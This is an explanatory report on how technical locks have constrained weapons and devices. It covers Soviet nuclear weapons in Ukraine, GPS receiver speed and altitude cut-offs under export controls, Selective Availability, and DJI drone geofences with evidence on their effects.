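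It is uncertain whether Ukraine ever tried to take control of the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. In 1993 the Russian military and the CIA allegedly detected Ukrainian attempts to interfere with the command system. Sinovets and Budjeryn found these reports difficult to corroborate or to distinguish from Russian efforts to pressure Ukraine. General Lopata, a former chief of Ukraine's General Staff, told them that the staff never received orders to work out how to take control. The Ukrainian case is therefore not evidence that the Soviet locks withstood a determined attempt by a state to bypass them.

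Russia does not seem to have wanted to rely on the nuclear locks. In January 1992 Yeltsin told the American secretary of state, James Baker, that Russia was considering disabling the missiles outside Russia by swapping a minor component during routine maintenance, according to a declassified record of the conversation in the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016). In May 1993 a Russian official told the US embassy that Russia had removed the flight codes from all the cruise missiles at Ukrainian bases, according to the *Ukraine Chronology*, a timeline of the negotiations from an American archive.

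If that report is accurate, Russia could still reach weapons it no longer fully possessed. Ukraine did stop Russian engineers from servicing its long-range missiles, Time reported. This removed one opportunity for sabotage but left the missiles to deteriorate.

### Why the warheads left

The tactical weapons left Ukraine first, and their locks seem to have mattered little. Moscow had begun withdrawing them before the Soviet Union broke up. Kravchuk halted the transfers in early 1992, saying that Ukraine had no guarantee Russia was destroying the warheads, but the transfers resumed in April after the two countries agreed on a way to verify this. According to RFE/RL, some units in Ukraine were still taking orders from Moscow and sent the weapons away when their officers told them to.

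By Budjeryn's account, the last strategic warheads, those for long-range missiles and bombers, left Ukraine in May 1996, more than four years after independence. The longest estimate for gaining control of them was eighteen months, so if Ukraine had started in January 1992, it would have finished by mid-1993. The locks alone therefore cannot explain why Ukraine never controlled the weapons.

Keeping the weapons would have been expensive. Ukraine had no plants for enriching uranium, reprocessing nuclear material or making warheads. In mid-1993 its space agency estimated that enrichment and warhead plants and a new control system for the SS-24s would cost $3 billion in total. The foreign ministry estimated that reprocessing material from expired warheads would cost $400–500 million a year. Ukraine's economy was in crisis, and its nuclear power stations, which produced about 30 per cent of its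 energy, depended on Russian fuel.

The warheads were also ageing. Vitaly Kataev, a Russian military-industrial official, wrote in 1994 that they had a permitted life of 12 years and that those in Ukraine were already at least five to eight years old. He predicted that Ukraine would eventually ask Russia to take them and would pay for the transfer. As a Russian official, he had an interest in saying so, but Kravchuk also worried about depending on Russia for maintenance. An AI model's weights do not decay in this way, so anyone who has a copy can keep using it without a factory to maintain it.

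Most Ukrainian leaders do not seem to have wanted a permanent nuclear force. In 1990 Ukraine had declared that it intended to become non-nuclear, partly because of the Chernobyl disaster and partly because it could not be fully independent while Moscow ran an arsenal on its soil. Sinovets and Budjeryn argue that Ukraine later claimed to own the weapons mainly to bargain for money and security. General Tolubko, a member of parliament who had commanded a missile division, openly favoured a nuclear deterrent, but he thought Ukraine could afford one only by running it jointly with Russia. The foreign ministry objected that this would require a close alliance with Moscow, which Ukraine was trying to avoid.

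In January 1994 Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's power stations in return for the nuclear material in the warheads, with American funding. The United States also paid to dismantle missiles and bombers. Ukraine received relief from oil and gas debts as part of the deal, according to the National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024). In November the Ukrainian parliament voted to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in December the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum, which contained the security assurances that Russia later broke.

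Moscow's control over launches probably helped by ruling out a quick seizure. In the spring of 1992, when Ukraine and Russia were quarrelling over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet, Ukraine could not threaten to fire the missiles. Gaining control of them would have taken many people months, and other governments might have noticed. Participants at a 2019 conference on the Budapest Memorandum thought Russia would at least have tried to sabotage such a project, and might have attacked. The delay gave negotiators time, but they still had to offer Ukraine something better than control of the missiles.

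Ukraine also depended on Russia for much of what it needed to keep the arsenal working. State A, in the earlier example, would not depend on another state in this way, so State B could not count on the same delay.

### American bombs in Europe and other countries' locks

The United States still keeps nuclear bombs at air bases in Europe, roughly 100 by independent estimates. As in 1960, allied pilots would drop some of them in a war, and American troops guard them. But the bombs now have permissive action links (PALs), so a pilot who took off without permission would be carrying a locked weapon.

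American officials have sometimes wanted rival or unstable nuclear states to have such locks too. The Soviet Union declined the technology, and three decades later, after 2001, American officials considered sharing it with Pakistan. But Pakistani officers reportedly feared that an American lock would contain a hidden way to disable their weapons, which a state accepting a foreign lock cannot easily rule out.

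Much less is public about how other nuclear states control their weapons. Pakistan says it has developed its own coded locks, but outsiders have not been able to check this. Israel and North Korea disclose almost nothing. France once kept a nuclear device from rebels without using a lock. During the generals' revolt against President de Gaulle in the early 1960s, the government ordered the device, which was in Algeria, to be detonated so that the rebels could not take it.

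China and India have traditionally stored many of their warheads separately from their missiles. This gives some of the protection of a lock, because someone who seizes a missile still has to find a warhead. The protection ends when commanders put the two together, which they are most likely to do in a crisis.

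## Speed and altitude limits in satellite navigation receivers

A satellite navigation receiver computes its position and speed from the signals of GPS or a similar system. Many civilian receivers stop reporting these at very high speeds or altitudes. The limit is meant to keep a cheap civilian part from guiding a ballistic missile. Unlike the lock on a nuclear weapon, it has no code that unlocks it. The holder usually owns the receiver and can buy as many more as they like.

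### How a receiver knows it is going too fast

Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. The receiver notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get a distance. Its own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, which throws off every distance by the same amount:

measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × clock error)

A receiver has to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs signals from at least four satellites. The same calculation gives its height.

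Most receivers measure speed using the Doppler shift, the change in a signal's frequency when its source and the receiver move towards or away from each other. If a receiver moves at 600 metres per second (m/s) straight towards a GPS satellite, the main civilian signal, at about 1,575 million cycles a second, reaches it about 3,150 cycles a second higher. The receiver corrects for the satellites' own motion and combines the shifts from several of them to find its speed and direction.

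The limit acts only after the receiver has calculated its speed and height. The firmware, which is the stored software that runs the device's hardware, compares these values with stored thresholds and withholds the result if they are too high. The comparison takes very little code, and the rest of the receiver would work just as well without it.

Some receivers would fail at high speed even without a cut-off. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7,600 m/s, which can shift the frequency of the signals it receives by some 40,000 cycles a second. On the ground, the shift rarely exceeds 5,000. A receiver that searches only the narrower range may never find the signals in orbit.

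### Where the thresholds came from

Hobbyists and manufacturers often speak of the "CoCom limits" of 1,000 knots (about 515 m/s) and 60,000 feet (about 18,000 metres). CoCom was the committee through which Western countries coordinated restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 until it disbanded in March 1994.

The name "CoCom limits" is probably a mistake, because the speed and altitude thresholds appear to come from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal arrangement among states to restrain exports of missiles, large drones and their parts. Britain's *The Export of Goods (Control) Order 1994* (1994) has a general entry for GPS receivers, which covers encryption and anti-jamming antennas but not speed or altitude. The two thresholds appear in a separate entry, 7A105, for receivers designed or modified for certain rockets. That number belongs to a series that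 governments use for MTCR items. The American rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *22 CFR Part 121* (2002) also list the two thresholds as an MTCR item. An older CoCom list might have contained them too.

The MTCR has since changed the rule. Item 11.A.3 of the MTCR's *Technical Annex* (2024) covers receivers "designed or modified for airborne applications" that can provide navigation information above 600 m/s, at any altitude. It also covers airborne receivers with military decryption or special protection against jamming, and any receiver designed for missiles and drones that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. Member states apply the list through their own laws. They have more freedom over parts like these than over complete large missiles, according to the MTCR's handbook (2017).

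According to Kim's *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment* (2022), the U.S. State Department's munitions list covers receivers specially designed for military use. The Commerce Department controls civilian airborne receivers that work above 600 m/s under entry 7A105, and most ordinary receivers under the much less restrictive entry 7A994. The State Department's 2016 revision left the "vast majority" of civilian equipment outside the munitions rules, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *ITAR Controls on GPS/GNSS Receivers Updated* (2016).

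### Does the law order the cut-off?

These rules require an exporter to get a licence for a receiver that can work past the threshold, but none of them requires the receiver to switch itself off. A maker that adds a cut-off takes its product out of the controlled category and can sell it abroad with much less paperwork. NovAtel, a Canadian manufacturer, lists a top speed of 600 m/s on the product sheets of some of its receivers and attributes the figure to export licensing.

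The maker can therefore ship the same hardware without the cut-off if it applies for a licence and the government grants one.

Makers once had a stronger reason to add the limit. Under the American rules of 2001 and 2002, a receiver designed to work above 60,000 feet and at 1,000 knots or more needed a State Department licence, even if it was not meant for aircraft. A cheap receiver for hikers could therefore legally count as a munition if its maker left out a simple check on speed and altitude. The Export Administration Regulations' *Category 7* (2001) included a warning to exporters about this in its entry for ordinary navigation equipment.

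Today a manufacturer could argue that a receiver designed for cars is not designed for airborne use and so needs no cut-off. Many manufacturers keep one anyway, probably because it costs almost nothing and avoids a dispute with the licensing office.

Few exporters seem to apply for a licence instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Military Electronic Equipment and Other Items* (2018) added the full MTCR item to entry 7A105, and the bureau expected the whole rule to produce 12 licence applications a year. That figure also includes receivers with certain anti-jamming antennas, so the number for fast receivers may be smaller.

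### What a speed limit can keep out

A ballistic missile gets nearly all its speed while its engine burns, and then coasts like a thrown stone. If one ignores the air and the Earth's curvature, the greatest distance it can cover is

range = speed² ÷ g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². A missile whose engine stops at 600 m/s can travel about 37 km. To travel 300 km, it needs about 1,700 m/s. The German V-2 rocket of 1944 reached about 1,600 m/s and flew roughly 300 km, so the estimate is reasonable.

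A receiver limited to 600 m/s therefore cuts out well before such a missile finishes accelerating. This matters because small errors in the final speed cause large errors in where the missile lands. At a final speed of 1,700 m/s, an excess of 1 m/s makes the missile overshoot by about 350 metres.

The cut-off denies missile builders a cheap source of accuracy, but it does not stop them from building missiles. The V-2 flew decades before GPS, using gyroscopes and other instruments that sensed its motion, though it often missed by kilometres. States have since made such instruments far more accurate, so the cut-off is most useful against builders who cannot make or buy good ones. There is no well-documented case of a missile programme that failed because its receivers cut out, but a government would have little reason to publicise such a failure.

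The formula does not apply to winged aircraft and missiles, which can fly long distances at speeds well below 600 m/s. A propeller-driven attack drone such as the Iranian-designed Shahed-136 flies at about 50 m/s and can cover 1,800 km in ten hours. A subsonic cruise missile flying at 250 m/s covers the same distance in two hours.

Lowering the speed threshold would not help. A limit low enough to disable the cruise missile's receiver would also disable an airliner's, since both cruise at about 250 m/s, and one low enough to disable the drone's would disable those on most light aircraft. Designers of nuclear locks had the same difficulty with demolition charges.

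Export law can restrict a receiver based on its intended use, which the receiver itself cannot detect. But the MTCR's wording leaves a gap. Item 11.A.3 covers receivers designed for missiles and drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, and a Shahed-136 weighs only about 200 kg in total. The item covers a receiver designed for that drone only if it has one of the listed features, such as military decryption. National rules on military equipment and sanctions may still forbid the sale.

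### Civilian parts in weapons in Ukraine

Investigators who dismantled Russian Orlan-10 drones in Ukraine found satellite navigation modules from u-blox, a Swiss company that makes them for cars and other civilian products. The Orlan-10 is a small propeller aircraft that finds targets for artillery. Ukrainian officials have also reported u-blox modules in the Lancet, a propeller-driven attack drone.

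The company forbids customers to use its products in weapons and stopped selling to Russia after the 2022 invasion. But nothing in the modules enforces the ban on weapons use, and modules that small can pass through many resellers. The speed limit in the modules made no difference, because neither drone flies fast enough to reach it.

Jamming has been a much greater obstacle for drones in Ukraine than speed and altitude limits. A jammer drowns out the weak satellite signals with noise, whatever the receiver's speed. Both sides have responded with antennas made of several elements. A processor combines the signals from these elements so that the receiver picks up almost nothing from the jammer's direction.

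These antennas have also become harder to restrict because civilian aircraft and ships need protection from jamming too. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), an interim rule issued that January, removed such antennas for satellite navigation from the munitions list and left them to the Commerce Department. The State Department noted that other countries that produce the antennas do not control them as munitions. A buyer refused by an American company could therefore buy one abroad.

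### Who lost their signal

The old rule applied only to receivers that worked above 18 km while moving faster than 515 m/s, so a maker could comply by cutting off the output only when the receiver passed both thresholds. Some makers did this, but others cut it off when the receiver passed either one.

Concorde cruised at about 600 m/s but no higher than 60,000 feet. A receiver that shut off only above both the speed and altitude limits would have worked for the whole flight, while one that shut off above either limit would have failed for much of the Atlantic crossing.

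The table compares these two designs with a cut-off based on the present 600 m/s. The speeds and heights are typical round numbers.

| Vehicle | Speed and height | Cut-off past both old thresholds | Cut-off past either | Cut-off above 600 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller attack drone | 50 m/s, below 5 km | Works | Works | Works |
| Subsonic cruise missile | 250 m/s, often below 1 km | Works | Works | Works |
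| High-altitude balloon | Below 50 m/s, up to 30 km | Works | Stops above 18 km | Works |
| Fast amateur rocket | 700 m/s at 8 km | Works | Stops while fast | Stops while fast |
| Ballistic missile with a 300 km range | 1,700 m/s, up to 75 km | Stops above 18 km | Stops during engine burn | Stops during engine burn |
| Satellite in low orbit | 7,600 m/s at 500 km | Stops | Stops | Stops |

The stricter design hurt balloonists most. Schools and hobbyists send up cameras and instruments under balloons that burst at about 30 km, and the payload comes down by parachute. A receiver that cuts out at 18 km misses the highest part of the flight, including the burst. It may start working again on the way down, but until then the people chasing the payload have to guess where it has drifted.

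Some receivers also have a default mode for walkers and cars that stops working at an altitude of about 12 km. This limit is there to improve accuracy, not to prevent use in missiles, because the receiver calculates more accurately if it can assume that it is near the ground. The owner can switch to an airborne mode.

Amateur rocketeers usually lose the signal for only part of the flight. They can measure the fast part with a barometer and an accelerometer, and they mainly need satellite navigation to find the rocket after it lands. High acceleration at launch can also make a receiver lose the satellites, so the cut-off is not necessarily the cause of a gap in the data.

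Builders of small satellites cannot work around the limit in this way, because their receivers exceed every threshold for as long as they are in orbit. An ordinary module bought by a university team will therefore never report its position in space.

### Ways around the limit

Satellite builders can buy receivers without the cut-off from several manufacturers if they have the necessary export approval. Kim explains that American receivers for spacecraft have their own export-control entry, which lets exporters send them to 37 allied countries without an individual licence. The MTCR's list also allows governments to export a controlled receiver as part of a satellite or a crewed aircraft. The state therefore decides who gets a receiver without the limit.

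A buyer who cannot get approval can use a software receiver. An ordinary receiver uses a specialised chip to find the satellite signals and calculate the position. In a software receiver, a general-purpose radio digitises the signals and a computer program processes them. The operators of GPS and similar systems publish the format of their civilian signals so that anyone can build equipment for them. Researchers have also published complete receivers as open-source code, which lets whoever compiles the program decide whether to include a speed limit.

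The MTCR's list includes software specially designed for the use of controlled receivers, but the regime generally exempts software in the public domain. Even with an unlocked program, which removes the export limit, running a receiver of this kind on a missile would take skill, because the receiver has to track rapidly changing signals under heavy vibration.

Russia's GLONASS, China's BeiDou and the European Union's Galileo also weaken the limit, but indirectly. Switching a receiver from GPS to BeiDou would not by itself remove the cut-off, which acts on the calculated speed whichever satellites supplied the signals. The MTCR's rule covers all these systems. But the additional systems support receiver industries in more countries, and China, which makes large numbers of receivers, is not a member of the regime. A buyer may therefore be able to find a maker that never added the limit.

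In all these cases, the limit on the locked receiver stays in place, and the buyer uses a different receiver instead. Makers usually cannot tighten the limit on a receiver they sold years ago. The same is true of many drones that use their position to stay out of forbidden zones. A satellite internet company, however, can use its own network to change the speed at which its terminals work.

### Selective Availability: blurring the signal itself

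The United States once limited civilian navigation through the satellites rather than in the receivers. Under a policy called Selective Availability, it made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, mainly by adding small, changing errors to the satellites' clocks. A clock error of a third of a millionth of a second shifts a measured distance by 100 metres. Military receivers had keys that let them remove the errors.

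Civilian users could expect a horizontal position accurate to within about 100 metres 95 per cent of the time. That was good enough for a ship in the open sea but not for a pilot landing in fog. The limit applied to every civilian receiver, and nobody could remove it by altering the receiver's firmware, because the civilian signal did not contain the correct information.

Users found a way around it by measuring the error. Suppose an operator puts a receiver at a point whose position surveyors already know. It can calculate the true distance to each satellite and subtract this from the measured distance. The difference is the error, which the operator then broadcasts by radio. A satellite's clock error affects every receiver that is listening to it by the same amount, so other receivers in the area can subtract it too:

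corrected distance = measured distance − error at the known point

This method, differential GPS, typically reduced errors to a few metres. The artificial errors changed over minutes, so users needed fresh corrections every few seconds, which were not difficult to send by radio. The corrections also removed some natural errors, and could make a civilian receiver more accurate than a military one without them.

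By the 1990s the US Coast Guard was broadcasting corrections that let ships overcome Selective Availability, the military's limit on the accuracy of civilian receivers. The military itself turned Selective Availability off during the 1990–91 Gulf crisis, because it did not have enough military receivers and had bought thousands of civilian ones for its troops.

In 1996 President Clinton announced that the United States intended to stop blurring civilian GPS signals within a decade, and he ended the practice on 1 May 2000. Correction signals had made the blurring fairly easy to avoid, but civilian users were still paying for equipment to receive them. The government also said it had shown that it could deny GPS to an enemy in one region without degrading it elsewhere. Civilian errors fell overnight to roughly 10 to 20 metres.

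The United States also kept control over the signal itself. In 2002 its export rules still required a notice on receivers that used the P-code, a more precise signal intended mainly for the military, warning buyers that the signal "may be switched off without notice". By 2025 the Department of State no longer considered the P-code's extra precision a critical military advantage, and instead stressed the encrypted service's ability to work in difficult conditions.

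For several years after 2000, the satellites could still blur civilian GPS signals, and other countries had only an American promise that the blurring would not return. In 2007 the government announced that its next generation of satellites, GPS III, would not be able to do it. Foreign governments could not inspect the satellites, but anyone with a receiver at a known point could have detected renewed blurring within minutes.

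## Drone geofences

Many consumer drones have carried a geofence, a boundary on a stored map that changes what a device will do depending on whether it measures its position as inside or outside. DJI, a Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, began fitting geofences in 2013, mainly to keep its customers away from airports, though no law required it to. By early 2025 DJI had replaced the blocks on flight with warnings in the United States, and it had made or was completing the same change in Britain and the European Union.

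### From satellite signal to refusal

The drone finds its position from satellite navigation signals, and its software compares this position with a map of zones, as Leswing explained in *Why Your Drone Can’t Fly Near Airports Anymore* (2015). For a circular zone, the software only has to check whether the drone's distance from the centre is less than the radius. For an irregular zone, a standard method is to imagine a straight line from the drone to a point far outside the zone and count how many times the line crosses the boundary. If the number is odd, the drone is inside the zone.

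Hunterbrook Media's *CHINA’S DJI, WORLD’S LARGEST DRONE MANUFACTURER, NO LONGER BLOCKS FLIGHTS OVER AIRPORTS* describes how DJI's geofences controlled its drones. Inside a no-fly zone, a drone would not take off. If it reached the edge of a zone from outside, it slowed down and hovered. If it got inside while flying, it landed by itself, and the pilot could steer it sideways as it descended but not make it climb.

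The check depended on an accurate, up-to-date map. Airports and prisons stay in the same place, so a map of them remains useful for a long time. Restrictions around a wildfire or a football match may last only hours or days, and the drone had to download them through the pilot's app. A pilot who had not connected to the internet before take-off could fly into a new restricted area without the drone reacting.

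Some pilots have a good reason to fly in a restricted area, such as inspecting an airline's parked aircraft. DJI let them unlock their drones, but only temporarily. In some zones, pilots could do this themselves through an account verified with a phone number and credit card. This identified the pilot to DJI but didn't show whether the authorities had given permission. In the most sensitive zones, pilots had to apply to DJI, where staff reviewed each request. This could take several days, according to VICE's *Why Is Drone Manufacturer DJI Trying to Fight ISIS?*.

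### From airports to graded zones

In January 2015 a government employee crashed a DJI Phantom drone on the grounds of the White House. DJI responded with an update that blocked flights over Washington and around more than 10,000 airports. Fortune (2015) reported that most owners could decline the update and would only miss later features.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier predicted that the update would fail in the same ways as digital rights management, the software that tries to stop people from copying films and music (*Programming No-Fly Zones into Drones*, 2015). A drone, like a pay-TV card, is in the hands of a customer whom nobody is watching.

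DJI announced a larger upgrade in November 2015, which added temporary restrictions and the self-service unlock. It called the update "mandatory". A US senator had proposed a bill to require geofences on every drone sold in America, but it stalled. A lawyer who spoke to Leswing thought the industry hoped to hold off "draconian legislation" by acting first.

More zones followed in 2016. In 2018, DJI reshaped some airport zones into something like a bow tie, according to AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots. Aircraft come in low along the line of the runway, so a zone needs to reach further beyond the runway's ends than to its sides.

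### What the blocks and warnings did

The best measurement of the geofence comes from Tampa, Florida, where Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues (2019) recorded 258 drone flights over 19 days for *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope*. They used AeroScope, a DJI receiver that picks up signals identifying the company's drones, and compared the flights with DJI's map. By then the map had four grades of zone, which could overlap.

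| Zone | What the pilot faced | Flights detected inside |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A message | 227 (88%) |
| Enhanced Warning | A message to acknowledge before continuing | 129 (50%) |
| Authorization | A block that a verified user could lift | 2 (under 1%) |
| Restricted | A block that needed DJI's approval to lift | 0 |

Wallace and the other researchers concluded that geofences worked only if they restricted the flight. They had reached much the same conclusion in an earlier study at Daytona Beach, which AVweb reported.

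The Tampa figures probably overstate the difference between blocks and warnings. The study could not count pilots who decided not to fly after reading a warning, because there was no flight to detect. The Restricted Zones probably covered much less of the city than the Warning Zones, so fewer pilots would have flown in them anyway. AeroScope detects only DJI drones, so the table omits any flights by other makes in Restricted Zones.

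Even so, only two flights entered a zone that required an unlock. This is good evidence that blocks restrained ordinary owners, most of whom had no strong reason to fly there, but little evidence of how well blocks work against a determined intruder.

### How owners got past the fence

The geofence checks the drone's position in software that the owner possesses, so anyone who can change the software can remove the check. Some owners kept old firmware that had no geofence, and others installed modified versions. By 2017 at least one company was selling chips that disabled the no-fly zones.

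DJI could fix a weakness with an update but could not make every owner install it. Not all the buyers were planning illegal flights. The fence also stopped people who had official permission, and some owners disliked having a manufacturer decide where they could fly. Adam Lisberg, a DJI spokesman, told VICE that the company had surely lost business to makers without such a system.

The fence also depended on the satellite signal. A drone with no position fix cannot determine whether it is in a zone, and one that receives false signals checks the wrong location. False signals can also trigger the fence against the owner's wishes. From about 2016, navigation receivers near the Kremlin sometimes showed their location as Vnukovo airport, well outside central Moscow. Many researchers suspected that the Russian authorities were trying to trigger the airport no-fly limits built into drones, though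 the authorities did not explain the signals.

Buying a different drone was easier than any of this. Many manufacturers offered no geofence, and hobbyists can build a drone from parts. Lisberg said the system was "not designed to be undefeatable".

### Iraq, Syria and Ukraine

In late February 2017, DJI added zones that covered large parts of Iraq and Syria. Islamic State was using small drones there, and American-backed Iraqi forces were attacking the group in Mosul. Kevin Finisterre, a security researcher, found the new zones in DJI's software and mapped them, according to IBTimes UK. The publication suggested that the United States and NATO might have pressured DJI. Lisberg would not say whether a government had asked for the zones, so any American role is speculation.

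The effect of the zones is also unknown. Islamic State was building its own drones as well as buying them, and Lisberg said DJI did not want an "arms race" with people determined to misuse its products. The zones applied to fighters and journalists alike, but journalists were more likely to install the update and wait for permission.

Ukraine faced a similar problem after Russia invaded in 2022, because both armies used DJI drones. That March, a Ukrainian minister asked DJI to stop Russian forces from using its products. DJI replied that it could geofence the whole country if Ukraine formally asked, but that this would affect every DJI drone there. Ukrainian troops depended on these drones, and DJI's Mavic 3 became one of the war's standard aircraft for reconnaissance and dropping grenades.

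Both sides have flown DJI drones with modified firmware. One Russian version, known as 1001, removes factory restrictions and hides identifying signals. The signals were often a greater danger to soldiers than the restrictions, because they included the pilot's position, and an enemy with a suitable receiver could direct artillery at that position.

There is good evidence that the modified firmware exists and that troops use it, but no reliable count of the drones that run it. There is also no well-documented battle in which an unmodified drone's geofence made a difference. Both armies also fly enormous numbers of attack drones that are assembled from hobby parts and have no geofence.

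### Why DJI took the blocks away

DJI began replacing flight blocks with warnings in January 2024 in Britain and several EU countries, including Belgium, France and Germany. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and DJI scheduled the remaining EU countries for January 2025, according to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*. The change took effect in the United States on 13 January 2025. DJI (2025) announced that its former no-fly zones there would become "Enhanced Warning Zones", based on maps from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). DroneXL (2025) reported that pilots around airports could now dismiss the warning by ticking a box to accept responsibility for the flight.

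DJI gave delay as one reason for the change. The FAA has an automated system, LAANC, that can approve flights near many airports almost instantly. A pilot with this approval still had to ask DJI for an unlock and wait for someone to review the request. DJI said the delay was worst for public safety agencies doing lifesaving work. The company had also based its airport zones on an international standard that did not always match the FAA's maps, so the geofence could block a legal flight or allow an illegal one.

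DJI also argued that the pilot, not the manufacturer, should be responsible for flying legally, a view aviation regulators share. It described the fence as an educational tool that had never been meant for enforcement. This agrees with what Lisberg said in 2017, but not with how the strictest zones worked, because the fence there prevented drones from taking off.

Cost also mattered. The Verge's *DJI explains why it won’t stop drones from flying* reported, after interviewing two DJI managers, that ending the reviews would save the company money on staff.

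One critic, former DJI head of policy Brendan Schulman, said there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had made aviation safer, and worried most about pilots who knew little about airspace rules, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025). The Tampa results support this concern. These pilots had been the easiest for the geofence to stop, and they are also the most likely to tick a box without understanding it.

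Other critics suspected retaliation. The announcement came ten days after the US Commerce Department took a step that could lead to a ban on DJI's drones, as Moore noted in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*. DJI denied any political motive and said it had planned the American change months earlier. This is believable because the European changes began a year before, but politics may still have influenced the date.

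The FAA told Hunterbrook Media that it does not require manufacturers to provide geofencing, so DJI could stop without permission. DJI had paid for the reviews and lost some customers, while much of the benefit went to airports and other aircraft. Unlike makers of navigation receivers, it got no benefit under export rules from keeping the limit.

Hobbyists had spent years finding ways around the geofence on particular models, but DJI removed the blocks from most of its drones in the United States with one update. State A's pledge would have the same weakness if it depended only on State A's own policy, because State A could change that policy. DJI at least announced its decision, and any customer could check what the drone now did.

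### The collision over Los Angeles

On 9 January 2025, four days before the American change, a small DJI drone hit an aircraft fighting wildfires in Los Angeles. (Moore dates the collision to 8 January.) The collision made a hole about 3 by 6 inches in the wing and put the aircraft out of service for roughly five days. The drone's pilot had launched it from a car park in Santa Monica to look at the fire damage, and lost sight of it. The pilot later pleaded guilty to unsafe operation and paid more than $65,000 in restitution. According to DroneXL (2026), defence lawyers cited the failure of DJI's geofence as a mitigating factor.

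DJI's American no-fly zones were still in force when the collision happened, so it could not have been a test of DJI's decision to switch to warnings, although DroneXL also called it one.

The collision may not have tested the fence either. Moore found that the firefighting aircraft seemed to have stayed outside the temporary restricted areas that day. If so, the drone was also outside them when it hit the aircraft, and a working fence would not have stopped it there. DroneXL, however, reported that the drone crossed into a restricted area. In that case, the pilot's app may have lacked the latest restrictions, or the fence may have failed for some other reason. The flight was illegal either way, because American law forbids interfering with firefighting even where the FAA has not restricted the airspace.

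### Did more drones enter forbidden airspace?

No published study measures what happened after the blocks were removed. *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), by ASSURE, a university research group that the FAA funds, predicted more flights into protected areas. But its data predate the change, and it listed the actual effect as unknown.

The same group's next study covers flights up to November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*, DJI made more than 96 per cent of the drones detected, and 58 per cent of operations exceeded the altitude limits on the FAA's maps for drones near airports. Some of these pilots may have had special permission, and the reported results do not include a figure from before the change for comparison.

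Reports of drones near American airports offer a rough check. The first two figures below come from Drone Industry Review (2025), and the rest come from Magill (2026), *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*.

| Period | Reports to the FAA | DJI's American blocks |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 327 | In place |
| January–March 2025 | 411 | Ended on 13 January |
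| April–June 2025 | 617 | Gone |
| July–September 2025 | 532 | Gone |
| October–December 2025 | 304 | Gone |
| January–March 2026 | 320 | Gone |
| April–June 2026 | 601 | Gone |

Removing the blocks may not have caused the rise in reports of about a quarter between early 2024 and early 2025. A year later, with the blocks still gone, reports had fallen to slightly below the 2024 figure. There were 382 reports in the last quarter of 2019, when the blocks were in place, and 304 in the same quarter of 2025. The increases in spring and summer mostly reflect better flying weather.

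These numbers therefore show no lasting rise near airports, but a rise could easily go undetected because the numbers count reported sightings. In June 2026, an airline pilot reported hitting a drone near New York's Kennedy airport, but inspectors found no damage to the aircraft. The FAA's identification rules also came into force in 2024 and may have discouraged some drone pilots just as DJI was removing its blocks.

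The wildfire data are slightly more worrying. The US Forest Service reported 218 drone sightings over fires in 2025, compared with 125 in the previous seven years combined. The Los Angeles fires, which began before DJI's change, accounted for 184 of them. The other 34 are still nearly twice the earlier average of about 18 a year. DJI's change could have caused the increase, but so could better detection or a different fire season, and the numbers are small.

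Dedrone, which sells drone detection, counted more than 12,600 violations at sports and other large events in 2024, according to Commercial UAV News. That was 8 per cent more than in 2023, even though the geofence was still in place. Part of the rise might reflect changes in where Dedrone's sensors were.

### Identification in place of prevention

American regulators chose to make drones identifiable rather than require geofences. Under the Remote ID rules, a drone broadcasts an identifying number, its own position and the position of its pilot or launch site. DJI compares this to a licence plate. The broadcast does not stop the drone from entering a forbidden area, but it can help police find the pilot.

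Remote ID works only if the drone is broadcasting and someone nearby is listening. ASSURE put the range at about 10 miles or less and noted that the United States had no single detection network. Many flights last only minutes, so a pilot may have left before anyone arrives. In April 2025, FAA records showed Remote ID on about half of commercial registrations and 31 per cent of recreational ones. Recreational drones under 250 grams generally do not need it, and their owners can switch it off. The drone in the Los Angeles collision weighed less than 250 grams, and investigators traced its pilot from recovered fragments.

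Identification works better where police have prepared for it. After the collision, agencies in Los Angeles formed a team that could detect a drone when its pilot switched it on and send officers to the pilot's location. On one day during the fires, counter-drone teams intercepted 49 drones. Skores (2026), in *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events*, reported similar enforcement, including charges against a Texas man who had been trying to film a church in Houston. The threat of arrest may deter pilots who expect to be caught, but it does little to stop pilots who have not noticed the restriction.

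European rules require many new classes of drone to have "geo-awareness", meaning the drone can load official maps of restricted zones and warn its pilot about a possible breach. The rules do not generally require the drone to stop at the boundary. DJI's European drones now show the official national maps, which makes their warnings more accurate, but they no longer block pilots from entering restricted zones.

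An American executive order in June 2025 called for flight restrictions in a machine-readable format suitable for geofencing, which would make a new geofence easier to build (Drone Industry Review, 2025). But official data alone does not oblige manufacturers to block flights. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new foreign-made drone models (DroneXL, 2026), so the United States also has less influence over DJI than it might have had. Drones that people already owned could keep flying, with warnings instead of blocks.

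Remote ID shares a weakness with the old geofence because both depend on equipment in the owner's possession. In October 2026, DJI warned about a pirated copy of its flight app that let drones take off in zones that were still blocked and could also switch off Remote ID, the signal that would help police find the owner (Seyfferth, *DJI warnt vor einer Raubkopie seiner Drohnen-App, die Flugverbote aushebelt*, 2026).

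## Firmware locks on machine tools, tractors and graphics cards

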